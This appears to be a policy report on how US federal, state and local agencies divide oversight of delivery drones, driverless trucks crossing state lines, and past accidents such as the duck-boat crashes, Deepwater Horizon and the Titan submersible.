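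In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on its proposed Part 108 rule for 14 days, asking about the devices that make aircraft visible to drones. It treated comments on anything else, including local control, as out of scope. If the final rule differs much from the proposal, the changes will most likely be to right-of-way. Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the rule, and the White House has been reviewing it since 10 July. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the agency had not yet published it, so any changes remain unknown.

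The FAA has tested longer drone flights through a program called BEYOND, whose lead participants have included state transport departments, a city and a tribal nation. The first phase ended in 2024 after more than 70,500 flights, about 48,400 of them beyond the operator's sight, according to SkyTrade. AirPro News' *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration* (2026) reported that a second phase, announced in August 2026, would add up to eight participants. Local governments that take part help shape the trials in their own areas, which gives them more say than other local governments would have under the proposed rule.

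### Drones that look like a threat

Until December 2025, local police had no clear legal power to stop a drone heading for a crowded stadium. Congress had authorised only the Departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security to disable threatening drones, and only to protect certain facilities. The FAA warned local police and stadium owners that even buying or using detection equipment could break federal law. CSIS reports that the National Football League recorded more than 2,800 drones in restricted airspace near its stadiums in the 2023 season, up from about a dozen in 2017.

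The sightings in New Jersey showed how confusing this arrangement could be. From November 2024, residents reported strange lights at night, and speculation spread about foreign agents and secret government flights. Local police took the calls, the FBI collected tips, the FAA controlled the airspace, and the Department of Homeland Security had the power to disable a dangerous drone. Mayors and state officials pressed the federal government for an explanation, but none of these agencies had a clear duty to give one.

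In mid-December the FBI, the FAA and the departments of defence and homeland security issued a joint statement concluding that people had seen lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. The FBI had received more than 5,000 reports of sightings, which produced about 100 leads. In January 2025 the new administration shifted the emphasis, saying that the FAA had authorised many of the drones for research and other purposes.

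The ACLU and EPIC described the episode as "mass hysteria" and blamed it on the lack of transparency around drones. According to the official account, there was no hazard, so the episode was not strictly a regulatory gap. But several agencies each held part of the information and took about a month to tell the public what was in the sky. If one of the drones had been dangerous, local police would have had to wait for a federal team to deal with it.

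Under the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defence act of December 2025, state and local police may now detect, track and disable drones that pose a credible threat. Officers must first complete federal training and certification, and they may use only equipment that federal agencies have approved. These conditions are justified because a jammer can disrupt other radio signals and a disabled drone can fall on people or property.

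The act gives police a power but does not require any town to use it. A large city can train a unit for major events, while a small one will probably still call the FBI. CSIS considers it unclear whether local forces will be able to use the power effectively. The act does not help residents of Richardson, because a noisy delivery drone on its usual route is not a credible threat.

### One national authority or many local ones

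The argument for a single authority starts from safety. In the *Burbank* case, the Supreme Court reasoned that balancing safety and efficiency in the air requires "a uniform and exclusive system of federal regulation". If every suburb set its own height and equipment rules, a drone might have to obey three sets of rules on a ten-minute flight, and a pilot could not predict what the drones below would do.

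Businesses also object to the cost of complying with different laws. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, counted more than two dozen states with their own drone restrictions and called the result a "confusing patchwork". He wants the FAA to finish a rule, proposed in 2026, that would restrict flights near sensitive sites such as refineries, and he wants that rule to displace similar state and local laws. He also says the states acted because the federal government was late. Their laws therefore partly fill a federal gap, which would reopen if Washington displaced them before its own rule was working.

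Some drone operators accept a limit on federal control. DroneXL (2026) described a guide to commenting on that proposal. The guide would make airspace exclusively federal but preserve state law on trespass, privacy, land use and nuisance. That is close to the division Young left in place, although a nuisance suit against a delivery company would still have to avoid preemption under the Airline Deregulation Act.

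Cities have resisted broad federal control of drones for a decade. When the FAA issued its first small-drone rules, the National League of Cities praised the agency for acknowledging a role for city leaders (*In Win for Cities, Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Recognizes Local Authority*, 2016). The FAA has since interpreted that role more narrowly. The ACLU and EPIC now argue that airliners need uniform rules because they cross the whole country, whereas drones stay local and would probably have come under local control, like electric scooters, if they had been invented before airliners. Residents who dislike the traffic on their street can ask the council for speed bumps, but they have to petition a federal agency about traffic overhead. The groups want the FAA to let communities restrict or ban drones, with authority from Congress if necessary.

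Their comparison with scooters is weakest for the flights Part 108 would allow. Drones from a hub that serves 177 square miles have to cross several towns, and a ban in one would lengthen routes over the others. Newton's ordinance also shows why companies distrust even local rules with a reasonable purpose. It was meant to protect privacy but came close to banning drones.

The argument for uniform rules is much stronger for some subjects than for others. Altitude, equipment and right-of-way need one set of rules because aircraft share the same airspace. A hub's operating hours, or the number of flights it sends over one street, can differ between suburbs without making a collision more likely. Congress could let towns set those limits and still forbid outright bans, but a low enough limit on flights has the same effect as a ban, so somebody would have to decide how low a town may go.

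## Who regulates a driverless truck that crosses state lines?

NHTSA regulates the truck as a product, FMCSA regulates the company that runs it, and each state decides who may drive on its roads and by what rules. States therefore have far more say over a driverless truck than a town has over a delivery drone. No federal agency has to approve the driving software before the truck carries freight, and requirements differ from state to state.

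### Why the old division worked

For most of the history of trucking, the vehicle, the company and the driver were separate, so officials could usually tell which agency should handle a crash. If the brakes failed because of a bad design, NHTSA could seek a recall, and if they failed because of neglect, FMCSA could penalise the company. If the driver was speeding, a state trooper could write a ticket.

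State and federal regulators also rely on one another. States test and license truck drivers to federal standards. State officers carry out most roadside inspections, applying federal rules. States set most insurance requirements, but FMCSA sets a minimum for interstate carriers, which is $750,000 for ordinary freight.

Driving software is part of the vehicle and also does the driver's job. The trucks that Aurora and Kodiak, two American developers, are putting on the road have Level 4 automation, which means the system does all the driving, with no human ready to take over, but only on the roads and in the conditions its developer has validated. If such a truck pulls into the path of a car, that may be a product defect, a failure by the carrier and a traffic offence all at once.

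The Department of Transportation, the parent of both federal agencies, sees an advantage in this. Its September 2026 national strategy, summarised in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026), describes the federal and state roles as "increasingly complementary", because a truck that breaks a traffic law may also give NHTSA evidence of a defect.

Regulators have less control over a driverless truck before something goes wrong than after. A human truck driver must pass a state skills test, hold a medical certificate and stop after 11 hours at the wheel, but the software takes no such test. Vehicle makers in the United States certify their own products against federal standards, none of which measures how well a system drives. A truck that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can therefore meet them all, however badly its software drives.

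NHTSA can write a standard for driving software, but Congress has not required it to, a case of *power without duty*. According to *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026), the agency is preparing what the Department of Transportation calls the first objective performance standards for such systems. The next step is a request for comments, which comes before any draft rule.

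### From Dallas to Los Angeles

Suppose a Level 4 truck with nobody aboard leaves Dallas for Los Angeles on Interstates 20 and 10, which cross Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

A tyre fails near Abilene, and the truck stops on the shoulder. FMCSA's rules require "the driver" to warn approaching traffic, and the carrier is responsible if no warning is given. FMCSA now accepts flashing lights on the cab as that warning for trucks like this one. The Texas troopers and tow operator who respond need to know whether the truck might start moving again. Lockridge reported that FMCSA was still working on an emergency-response framework, which could cover how responders tell whether the system is on, reach a remote operator, switch the system off and move the truck. Until the agency finishes it, responders depend mainly on instructions from each company.

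At a weigh station, an inspector normally examines the truck and the driver's licence, medical certificate and record of hours. A driverless truck has no driver's papers to check and nobody to press the brake pedal while the inspector looks underneath. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of inspectors and carriers, has developed an alternative called an enhanced inspection. Specially trained employees of the carrier examine the truck before the trip, and officers along the route can see the result. In September 2026, *Heavy Duty Trucking* carried a notice that Kodiak and the weigh-station service PrePass were building a system for this. Officers would still decide whether to let a truck pass, but the carrier's own employees would have inspected it.

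Near El Paso, the truck speeds through a work zone and a trooper pulls it over. States enforce traffic laws, and they differ on who should get the ticket. Under a 2017 Texas law, the owner of the driving system counts as the operator, wherever that owner is. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, an officer sends a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

The trooper first has to realise that the cab is empty. NHTSA wants to allow special lights that would identify driverless vehicles, as Garner-Bunch (2026) reported in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*. NHTSA would set the vehicle standard, but in a situation like this one the lights would mainly help a state police officer.

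If the truck hits a stalled car in Arizona, state police investigate first. The company must report the crash to NHTSA under a standing order issued in 2021, which also applies when its truck only contributes to a collision between others. NHTSA may look for a defect and seek a recall. FMCSA may examine the carrier's safety practices, and the NTSB may also investigate. Anyone injured can sue under state law.

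Some officials could ask why the software failed to stop, but none is clearly required to find out. The company's duty to report the crash is firmer, but it rests on an order that NHTSA can amend or withdraw. The company may also have to tell FMCSA, but FMCSA's exemption requires that only if the warning lights were on, or should have been, at the time of the crash.

A second truck picks up the load and reaches the Colorado River. California, on the other side, does not allow a truck to run without a person behind the wheel.

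### What changes at the state line

Until 28 April 2026, California did not allow companies even to test autonomous vehicles that weighed more than 10,000 pounds. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles lifted the ban that day and gave its first heavy-truck permits to Aurora and Kodiak in August. Test trucks must have a safety driver behind the wheel and may not use roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less unless they are on a direct route between destinations. The second truck in the example would therefore need a safety driver at the river, and its company would need a permit.

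Supporters and opponents of the new rules both treat the permits as a first step. Lockridge (2026), in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, quoted Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, who called the rules "a major unlock for freight innovation". On 5 August, days before the permits came out, Teamsters California, the state's branch of the truckers' union, asked the Alameda Superior Court to repeal the rules.

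The union argues on procedural grounds that the department sidestepped its duty to study and publish the economic effects of allowing driverless heavy trucks, and did not properly weigh the risk to other road users. If the union wins on those grounds, the department could probably do the studies and adopt much the same rules again, which would delay the trucks rather than stop them.

A 2017 Texas law opened the state's roads to driverless vehicles without any special permit and stopped cities from making their own rules. Under a 2025 law, a company that runs vehicles commercially with nobody aboard needs an authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department. To get one, it must state, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and come to a safe stop if the system fails. It must also give the state a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with the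 vehicles. The department can suspend an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

Neither Texas nor California gives the software a driving test. Texas accepts a company's own certification and can withdraw permission later, but the certificate shows little more than the company's willingness to sign it. California makes companies start with a human safety driver, whose corrections make it harder to tell how the system would have done alone.

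No single count of the states that allow driverless trucks is reliable, because published counts measure different things. Industry counts usually find that about two dozen states, or roughly half, have laws expressly allowing vehicles to operate with nobody aboard. Some of these laws exclude heavy trucks or set conditions that make driverless trucking impractical. The counts also omit states with no law on the subject, where driverless trucks may be legal because nothing forbids them. California now permits testing but not driverless freight.

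For a carrier, the rules in the states along its route matter more than the total number of states that allow driverless trucks. If one state in the middle requires a driver, the carrier needs one for that stretch and a place at each end of it for the driver to get on and off.

### The warning triangles

One federal rule, which a truck with no one aboard cannot follow, has shown how a requirement written for human drivers can delay driverless trucks and how hard it is to judge a substitute. When a truck stops on a highway for anything other than a normal traffic stop, the driver must turn on the hazard lights. Within ten minutes, the driver must also set out warning devices, either three reflective triangles or at least six fusees (flares), at fixed distances in front of and behind the truck. If the truck is within 500 feet of a curve or the top of a hill, the driver must place them where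 traffic will see them in time.

In January 2023, Aurora and the driverless-car company Waymo, which then also had a trucking program, asked FMCSA for an exemption for themselves and "similarly situated companies". They proposed flashing amber lights high on the cab, so they also needed relief from a rule requiring a truck's outside lamps to burn steadily. By law, FMCSA can grant an exemption only if it is likely to be at least as safe as the rule it replaces. The agency received 51 public comments, of which 25 broadly supported the request and 25 raised concerns. It denied the request in December 2024.

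FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), the notice of refusal, reviews the companies' two studies in detail. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran the first, which Waymo sponsored, on a closed track with 48 drivers, half by day and half at night. Each drove past a stopped truck marked with either triangles or beacons. When the truck was on the shoulder after a curve in daytime, all 12 drivers noticed it with triangles, but only 9 of 12 did with beacons. Participants preferred the beacons for showing that a truck was there, but 8 in 10 of those who answered another question thought triangles were better for signalling that it had stopped.

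Aurora ran the second study on Interstate 45 in Texas, where sensors on a parked truck recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. Overall, 2.75% more of them responded to the beacons than to the triangles, but the triangles did better in five of the eight combinations of road shape and daylight. Aurora tested each device for only eight minutes in each combination, or about 64 minutes in total. Neither study included a truck with no warning device, so FMCSA could not tell whether motorists were reacting to the lights or just to a large parked truck. In both studies, a person had apparently switched the beacons on, so neither showed that the software would do it.

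FMCSA also objected that the request was too broad. The companies wanted permission for "any configuration of similar effectiveness", on any Level 4 truck, anywhere in the country. The agency wrote that it would consider a narrower application with better-defined lights.

Aurora instead asked the federal appeals court in Washington on 10 January 2025 to review the refusal, calling it arbitrary and capricious, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Fights FMCSA Ruling on Hazard Warnings*. The Trucker quoted Aurora's complaint that FMCSA had taken nearly two years "without asking any additional clarifying questions". The criticism has some merit, because FMCSA could have asked about the mounting height and the power supply long before it rejected the application for lacking detail.

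As far as the trade press has reported, no ruling followed. In October 2025, under a new administration, FMCSA gave Aurora a waiver that also covered any other Level 4 carrier that certified it would meet the conditions. CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company* (2025) reported on 23 October that the agency had not yet published the waiver in the Federal Register. Kodiak later told the agency that it was also using the waiver.

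| | Application refused in 2024 | First waiver, October 2025 | Exemption, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | Amber, high on the cab, or anything "of similar effectiveness" | Amber, set brightness, at least 100 inches up, two power sources | Amber, set brightness, fixed mounting points, two power sources |
| Carriers covered | All Level 4 operators | Aurora, and others that certify they comply | Aurora, and others that notify FMCSA and show they comply |
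| Time allowed to switch on | Immediate, by the companies' account | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Reports | None that FMCSA found adequate | Crashes within 5 days; a report after each term | Crashes within 5 days; a yearly report |
| Length | Several years | 3 months, renewable | 5 years |

FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) sets out the first waiver's terms. Operators had to stay mainly on interstate highways and could not carry passengers or hazardous materials. The waiver preempted conflicting state rules for trucks in interstate commerce. Each state could choose whether to adopt the same waiver for freight that stayed within its borders, so the legality of a truck's warning lights might depend on where its cargo was going.

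The waiver was convenient for FMCSA because, unlike an exemption, it does not require public notice and comment. By law, a waiver can last no more than three months and is meant for unique events, but FMCSA got around the limit by issuing it again. On 8 April, the agency granted Aurora a term that ended on 9 July (FMCSA, 2026), and it then issued another that ran to 9 October. Aurora's trucks were thus covered for about a year, and the public could not comment until April 2026, six months after the waiver began.

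That month FMCSA published Aurora's request for a five-year exemption. The notice, *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), lists as evidence the same two studies and the record of the first waiver. Between October 2025 and January 2026, 34 Aurora trucks covered more than 500,000 miles. Their beacons flashed for nearly ten hours in total without a fault, and no collisions occurred while a truck was stopped with its beacons on.

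Those ten hours are useful evidence that the lights work when the software activates them, which the earlier studies had not shown. They provide almost no evidence about collisions. If the beacons were so poor that a stopped truck was hit once every three hours and twenty minutes on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no collision in ten hours. Nobody thinks the beacons are that bad, but ten hours is too short to distinguish good beacons from mediocre ones.

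Commenters split much as they had in 2023. CDLLife quoted the Texas Trucking Association, which thought the beacons were at least as effective as triangles and hoped FMCSA would consider them for all trucks. Another commenter warned that drivers might not recognise a stopped vehicle until they were dangerously close.

FMCSA granted the exemption effective 7 October 2026. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*, reported that autonomous trucking companies welcomed it and that the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, questioned its safety. Cruz (2026), in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*, reported that FMCSA decided Aurora's studies and test data, together with the new conditions, showed that the beacons would be at least as safe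 as triangles. The agency added that the beacons spare a driver from walking into traffic.

This last reason is weak for a truck with nobody aboard, and FMCSA itself set the benefit to drivers aside in 2024 because the application was for trucks without them. The reason does apply to trucks that still carry a person, which the exemption also covers. The tighter conditions answered the agency's complaint about vaguely specified equipment and gave it reports to check the results. The problem of curves and hills is harder to dismiss, because a triangle can be placed where approaching drivers will see it, while the beacon has to stay on the truck. On a straight road the beacons may well be better, since they start sooner and cannot blow over.

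FMCSA had the power, the duty and most of the information it needed to act, so the dispute was not strictly over a regulatory gap. For almost three years, the agency enforced a rule that driverless trucks could not follow, which unintentionally restricted their use. No rule addressed the larger question of whether the software drives well enough.

### What the federal government has proposed

The department's September strategy, which covers fiscal years 2026 to 2030, is not binding and leaves NHTSA, FMCSA and the states in their existing roles. The Federal Highway Administration handles road signs and truck size, and the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration handles dangerous cargo. According to Lockridge, the department wants to encourage states to be more consistent but does not intend to preempt their traditional authority over the rules of the road.

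Some of the planned work would make it easier for driverless trucks to cross state lines without changing who regulates them. Fischer mentions one project to convert state traffic laws into a machine-readable format and another to share data about closures and lane shifts along interstate highways. The department insists that automated vehicles must be safe on existing roads, so neither project is a condition for deploying trucks.

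The most important item for trucks is FMCSA's planned rule on how its regulations apply when there is no driver. It could change the requirements on licences, drug and alcohol tests, driving, equipment, inspection and maintenance. FMCSA first asked for public comments in 2018 and asked again in 2023. It planned to publish a proposal in August 2026 but had not done so when the strategy came out on 3 September, and the department gave no new date. Any proposal would still have to go through comments and revision, so carriers will probably work under exemptions and existing rules for some time.

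The truck provisions of the BUILD America 250 Act would go further than the strategy. As Peters and colleagues described them, the Department of Transportation would have two years to write a national safety standard. Manufacturers would have to present a "safety case", a documented argument, backed by evidence, that their truck performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. NHTSA already has the power to regulate driving software but doesn't have to use it. The bill would make regulation mandatory, at least for trucks, but the duty would fall on the department, and the Secretary could decide which agency carried it out.

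The bill would also settle several questions that came up on the road to Los Angeles:

- Crash reporting for automated vehicles would no longer depend on an order that NHTSA can withdraw.
- Remote drivers would need commercial licences and would have to be in the United States, and time spent monitoring a truck would count towards their legal limit on driving hours.
- Trucks with placarded hazardous cargo, and vehicles that mainly carry children, would need a human operator on board.
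- Any truck could use cab-mounted beacons as its warning devices.

A committee drawn from labour, industry, police, insurers and safety groups would advise on the rest, including how many trucks one remote worker may look after.

Congress divides responsibility for trucks and vehicle safety much as the agencies do. The House transportation committee approved the truck bill in May 2026. By June, the energy and commerce committee, which oversees vehicle safety, had not agreed on the SELF DRIVE Act, the leading bill on automated vehicles in general, and had approved another vehicle-safety bill without any major provision on automated vehicles. So the transportation committee has approved a standard for driving software, although it does not normally write vehicle standards, while the committee that oversees vehicle safety has not. If Congress passed only the truck bill, a company that used the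 same software in a truck and a taxi would have to prove the software safe only for the truck.

In June 2026 Peters and colleagues expected the full House to take up the truck bill that month or the next, and noted that the Senate commerce committee was reportedly drafting legislation for both trucks and cars. The truck bill would allow beacons outright, so FMCSA's decision to grant an exemption for them in October suggests that the bill had not become law by then. Any bill that Congress has not passed will lapse when the congressional term ends on 3 January 2027.

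### Uniform rules, jobs and evidence

The industry's strongest argument is the one drone companies make about towns. A truck may cross three states in a day, and its software cannot sensibly be designed differently for each. Federal law already limits what states may require of trucks, and the bill would confirm that the limit covers driverless ones. That might not settle the matter, because a state that wanted to keep requiring a human on board could call this a licensing rule, which states control. The carriers would call it a safety rule, which federal law displaces.

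States have good reason to keep some control over driverless trucks, because their officers deal with the breakdowns, speeding and crashes. A state can also act on local experience faster than a federal agency can write a standard, as Texas did when it gave its motor vehicle department the power to suspend a company. States have less reason to judge the software separately, because fifty evaluations of one system would be expensive and most states would have to rely on the same company's data.

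Unions object to both the evidence and the process. The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, told FMCSA in the first beacon case that the companies should have petitioned for a new rule rather than an exemption. FMCSA decides exemptions on safety alone, so it does not weigh the effect on drivers' jobs. California requires its motor vehicle department to study economic effects, which gives the Teamsters an argument in state court that they could not easily make to FMCSA. The independent drivers' association has an obvious interest in slowing the trucks down, but FMCSA shared its view in 2024 that the beacon tests covered too few kinds of weather, light and road.

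Safety groups are divided. In 2023 the Institute for Safer Trucking supported the beacons because drivers run a "significant risk" when they set out triangles. The Truck Safety Coalition and two allied groups opposed them, citing the lack of performance standards for automated trucks. The National Fraternal Order of Police supported the exemption as a way to collect data for a wider rule.

There is not yet enough crash data to decide between them. By mid-April 2026, FMCSA had received no reports of crashes under the waivers, which covered only trucks with their beacons on or due to be on. In the United States, roughly 1.7 large trucks are involved in fatal crashes per 100 million miles they travel. At that rate, an ordinary fleet driving Aurora's 500,000 miles would have a more than 99% chance of avoiding a fatal crash. To show with 95% confidence that its trucks were no worse than average,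 a company would need about 175 million miles without a fatal crash. A fairer comparison would use only interstate highways, which are safer than most roads.

Aurora had 109 heavy trucks in April. It expected to have more than 200 automated trucks by the end of 2026 and projected that thousands could be running under the exemption within five years. At the rate its fleet drove during the first waiver, about 3,000 trucks would cover 175 million miles in a year. Regulators will therefore get the evidence they now lack from freight runs on public roads, and unless Congress or NHTSA acts first, the trucks will be on those roads before there is a federal standard for how they drive.

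## Have gaps between agencies caused accidents before?

Gaps between agencies probably contributed to at least two fatal accidents, the crash of a tourist vehicle in Seattle in 2015 and the loss of the Titan submersible in 2023. Investigators also criticised the regulators after the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010 and the sinking of a tour boat near Branson, Missouri, in 2018, but the main failures in each of those accidents fell within one agency's jurisdiction. Having a single regulator does not guarantee safety. One agency certified the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed about nine times as many people as the other four accidents combined.

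An accident can involve several regulators without being caused by the division between them. A stricter test of cause is whether a single regulator with power over the whole machine would probably have acted in time, and whether its action would have prevented the deaths.

| Accident | Deaths | Physical cause | Who shared the oversight | Part played by a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck vehicle, Seattle, 2015 | 5 | A front axle broke and the vehicle hit a coach | NHTSA, FMCSA, Coast Guard, Washington State | Probably contributed |
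| Duck vehicle, Branson, 2018 | 17 | Waves flooded an open hull in a storm | Coast Guard, NHTSA, FMCSA, Missouri | Present, but probably not a cause |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 | Gas escaped from a well and exploded on the rig | Minerals Management Service, Coast Guard, Marshall Islands | None in the blowout; possibly some in the emergency |
| Titan, 2023 | 5 | The hull collapsed at depth | Coast Guard, OSHA | Contributed |
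| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 346 | Software pushed the nose down on false sensor data | FAA | None between US agencies |

### The axle that nobody recalled

Ducks are tourist vehicles that drive through a city and then into the water. The Coast Guard inspects the hull and licenses the captain, FMCSA's rules apply on the road, NHTSA sets some of the vehicle standards, and states inspect the vehicles and license the drivers. The Congressional Research Service's *"Duck Boat" Accident Highlights Gap in Regulation* concluded that "no single state or federal agency has ultimate responsibility" for their safety.

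On 24 September 2015, a duck, a type of amphibious passenger vehicle, was crossing Seattle's Aurora Bridge when its front axle failed. It veered over the centre line and hit a coach, killing five of the coach's passengers. Another 71 people reported injuries, according to the NTSB's *Risk Assessment, Driver Distraction, and Seat Belts in Amphibious Passenger Vehicle Operations* (2016).

The builder, Ride the Ducks International, had known about the weakness for two years. NHTSA's *Chronology* records that the company found two broken axle housings in Branson in the summer of 2013. It suspected that the first had cracked when a crane lifted the vehicle after a tornado, but it had no explanation for the second. That October, in a service bulletin covering 57 vehicles, it told owners to strengthen the axle before the 2014 season and inspect the wheels daily until then. The company later counted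 43 of the 57 as repaired and four as wholly or partly dismantled. The other ten all belonged to the Seattle operator.

Unlike a service bulletin, which a company sends to its customers, a recall also goes to NHTSA, which can follow up on the repairs. The company issued no recall, and KING 5, a Seattle television station, reported that it had never registered with NHTSA as a manufacturer. NHTSA and the company did not discuss whether a duck was a "motor vehicle" until after the crash. NHTSA decided that it was and that the company had broken the law by not reporting the defect. The company agreed to pay a $480,000 penalty and spend $20,000 on complying with the settlement, with up to $500,000 more due for further violations, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT Issues Consent Order and Fines up to $1 Million*.

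NHTSA reached that decision under existing law, so it had the power before the crash. But it had no settled view of what a duck boat was, and as a result it did not have the defect report. MarineLink reported that NTSB chairman Christopher Hart spoke of "missing layers of safety oversight" in how companies built and maintained the vehicles. CBS News' *NTSB finds probable cause of deadly Seattle duck boat crash* lists loopholes in federal oversight alongside the mechanical failure and improper maintenance.

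The gap probably contributed to the crash, although either the builder or the operator could have prevented the crash without a regulator. A single regulator for ducks would not have had to decide whether they were motor vehicles, and the builder would have known where to report the cracks. A recall might still have failed, because owners are not required to make the repair. But the builder would have had to report its progress to NHTSA, and those reports could have shown that one operator was behind on repairs.

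Seat belts create another hazard when duck boats move from road to water. Passengers need belts on the road, and federal rules have required them in newly built vehicles of this class since November 2016, but a fastened belt can drown its wearer if the boat sinks. The NTSB asked the Coast Guard to have crews check that every passenger has unbuckled before the vehicle enters the water. It also asked NHTSA to adopt the Coast Guard's assumption that a passenger weighs 185 pounds, so that the same passengers would not be assumed to weigh less on land than on water. In 2020 the NTSB still rated NHTSA's response to that request unacceptable.

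### The hull that the Coast Guard chose not to change

At 6:32 p.m. on 19 July 2018, the National Weather Service warned of a severe thunderstorm over an area that included Table Rock Lake, near Branson. The tour boat Stretch Duck 7 entered the lake 23 minutes later with 31 people aboard. Under its certificate, the boat was not allowed to operate in winds above 35 miles per hour or waves above two feet. Within minutes gusts reached 73 miles per hour, and the boat sank about 250 feet from the exit ramp, drowning 17 people.

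NTSB's *Sinking of Amphibious Passenger Vessel Stretch Duck 7* (2020) traced the flooding to an air hatch on the bow, whose spring-loaded cover could be pushed open by about three pounds of weight. The company had fitted the cover in the late 1990s, after the Coast Guard pointed out that nothing could cut off air to the engine in a fire. The Coast Guard approved the design, which was suited to fires but could not keep out waves. Water then ran the length of the hull, which had no internal walls to stop it.

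The NTSB mainly blamed the company, for continuing its tours after the warning. It also found that the Coast Guard had contributed to the accident by not requiring reserve buoyancy, the spare watertight volume that keeps a flooded boat afloat. A fixed canopy and a closed side curtain trapped passengers, and investigators thought the Coast Guard's weak action on canopies had probably increased the number of deaths.

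Missouri registered ducks as boats, so it neither inspected them as road vehicles nor required licence plates. This gap was unrelated to the flooding of the hull. The Coast Guard had clear authority on the lake and knew of the hazard. Another duck, the Miss Majestic, had sunk in Arkansas in 1999, killing 13 people, and the NTSB had named inadequate Coast Guard oversight as a contributing factor. In 2002 the NTSB asked the Coast Guard to require reserve buoyancy. The Coast Guard refused that September, saying its existing rules and guidance were sufficient.

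The Coast Guard was, in practice, the only regulator of duck boats on the water. It had considered the hazard and chosen a weak control, so the failure was not a gap between agencies. The NTSB concluded that Stretch Duck 7 "likely would not have sunk" if the Coast Guard had followed the 2002 recommendation.

That conclusion is open to doubt. In April 2020 the Coast Guard told the NTSB that, according to its modelling, a duck has too little space below deck for the foam or watertight walls needed to keep it upright when flooded. The National Academies' *Options for Improving the Safety of DUKW Type Amphibious Vessels* describes two ducks that sank in Liverpool in 2013 despite added foam, and one in London that caught fire the same year when hot machinery ignited its foam. But if no old duck could have met a buoyancy rule, the rule would have taken them off the water, which would also have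 saved the passengers. The case for removing canopies is simpler because removing them needed no new engineering.

The NTSB issued 22 recommendations on duck boats between 1999 and 2017. By 2020, the recipients had satisfied nine and had rejected or did not plan to meet another nine. The other four were pending. In September 2023, the Coast Guard issued an interim rule on duck boats, which Congress had required after the Branson sinking (MarineLink, 2023).

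More than ten years after the Seattle crash, Congress is still trying to establish which rules cover amphibious vessels. Section 7317 of the Coast Guard Authorization Act of December 2025 orders the Coast Guard to study how current safety regulations apply to certain commercial amphibious vessels, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. The report is due by 18 December 2026. The Coast Guard has no authority over these vessels on the road.

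### A well, a ship and a foreign flag

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died, and the rig sank two days later. The cement at the bottom of the well had failed, the crew had misread a pressure test that should have revealed the leak, and the blowout preventer on the seabed did not seal the well.

Three authorities divided responsibility for the rig. The Minerals Management Service, an agency of the Interior Department, regulated the drilling and the well. The Marshall Islands, where the owner had registered the rig, was the flag state and had the main responsibility for its condition as a vessel. The Coast Guard made a more limited check, as it does for foreign vessels. Much the same division between well and vessel had confined the Coast Guard to "purely vessel issues" when it investigated Rig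 52 in 1997.

The official inquiry was split the same way, with the Coast Guard writing the volume on the explosion, evacuation and sinking, and the successor to the Minerals Management Service writing the one on the well. In its 2011 volume, the Coast Guard concluded that the Marshall Islands, the rig's flag state, had in effect abdicated its duty to inspect by leaving the work to private survey firms without checking aboard for itself. It also described how a clerical error by the Marshall Islands in classifying the rig had allowed it to operate with two people in command. A drilling manager was in charge while the rig was attached to the well, and the ship's master took over when it was under way or in an emergency. After the explosions, the master asked the manager for permission to disconnect from the well.

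A regulator's mistake made that failed handoff possible. It is uncertain whether the handoff contributed to the deaths. The crew tried to disconnect the rig, but the system failed. A clear chain of command might have saved the rig but not the eleven people who died, because they had been working in or near the area where the gas ignited.

One agency, the Minerals Management Service, regulated the well that blew out. A commission appointed by President Obama reported in January 2011 that the agency had no rule requiring the pressure test that the crew misread. The agency also lacked the staff and expertise to keep up with deepwater work, and it collected revenue from the drilling it regulated, which gave it a reason not to slow the industry down. Giving it authority over the ship as well would not have removed that conflict, and the government later broke the agency up.

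### Passengers called specialists

The Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 during a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. Its operator, the American company OceanGate, had built the hull from carbon fibre with titanium ends. The Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation reported in August 2025 that the carbon fibre near the front or a glued joint there had probably given way. Sensors had recorded signs of damage after a dive in 2022, but the company did not investigate them properly before diving again.

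No country had registered the Titan, and no government or classification society had certified it. American law requires a Coast Guard certificate for a submersible that carries even one paying passenger, but it treats scientific personnel on a research vessel differently. OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists", charged them up to $250,000 and presented the dives as research. This helped the Titan avoid inspection, even though the same research category had brought SpaceX's landing barge under inspection. The board concluded that OceanGate had deliberately created and exploited confusion about the rules, helped by its good reputation and by intimidating critics.

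The dives also took place in international waters, from a Canadian ship, so no American inspector would have come across the submersible during routine work.

David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, lost his job in early 2018 after raising safety concerns. He complained to OSHA, which handles claims of retaliation against seamen. OSHA passed his safety allegations to the Coast Guard, but neither agency followed through on them, and he dropped the complaint later that year. The board thought early intervention might have led the company to comply with the rules or abandon the Titanic dives.

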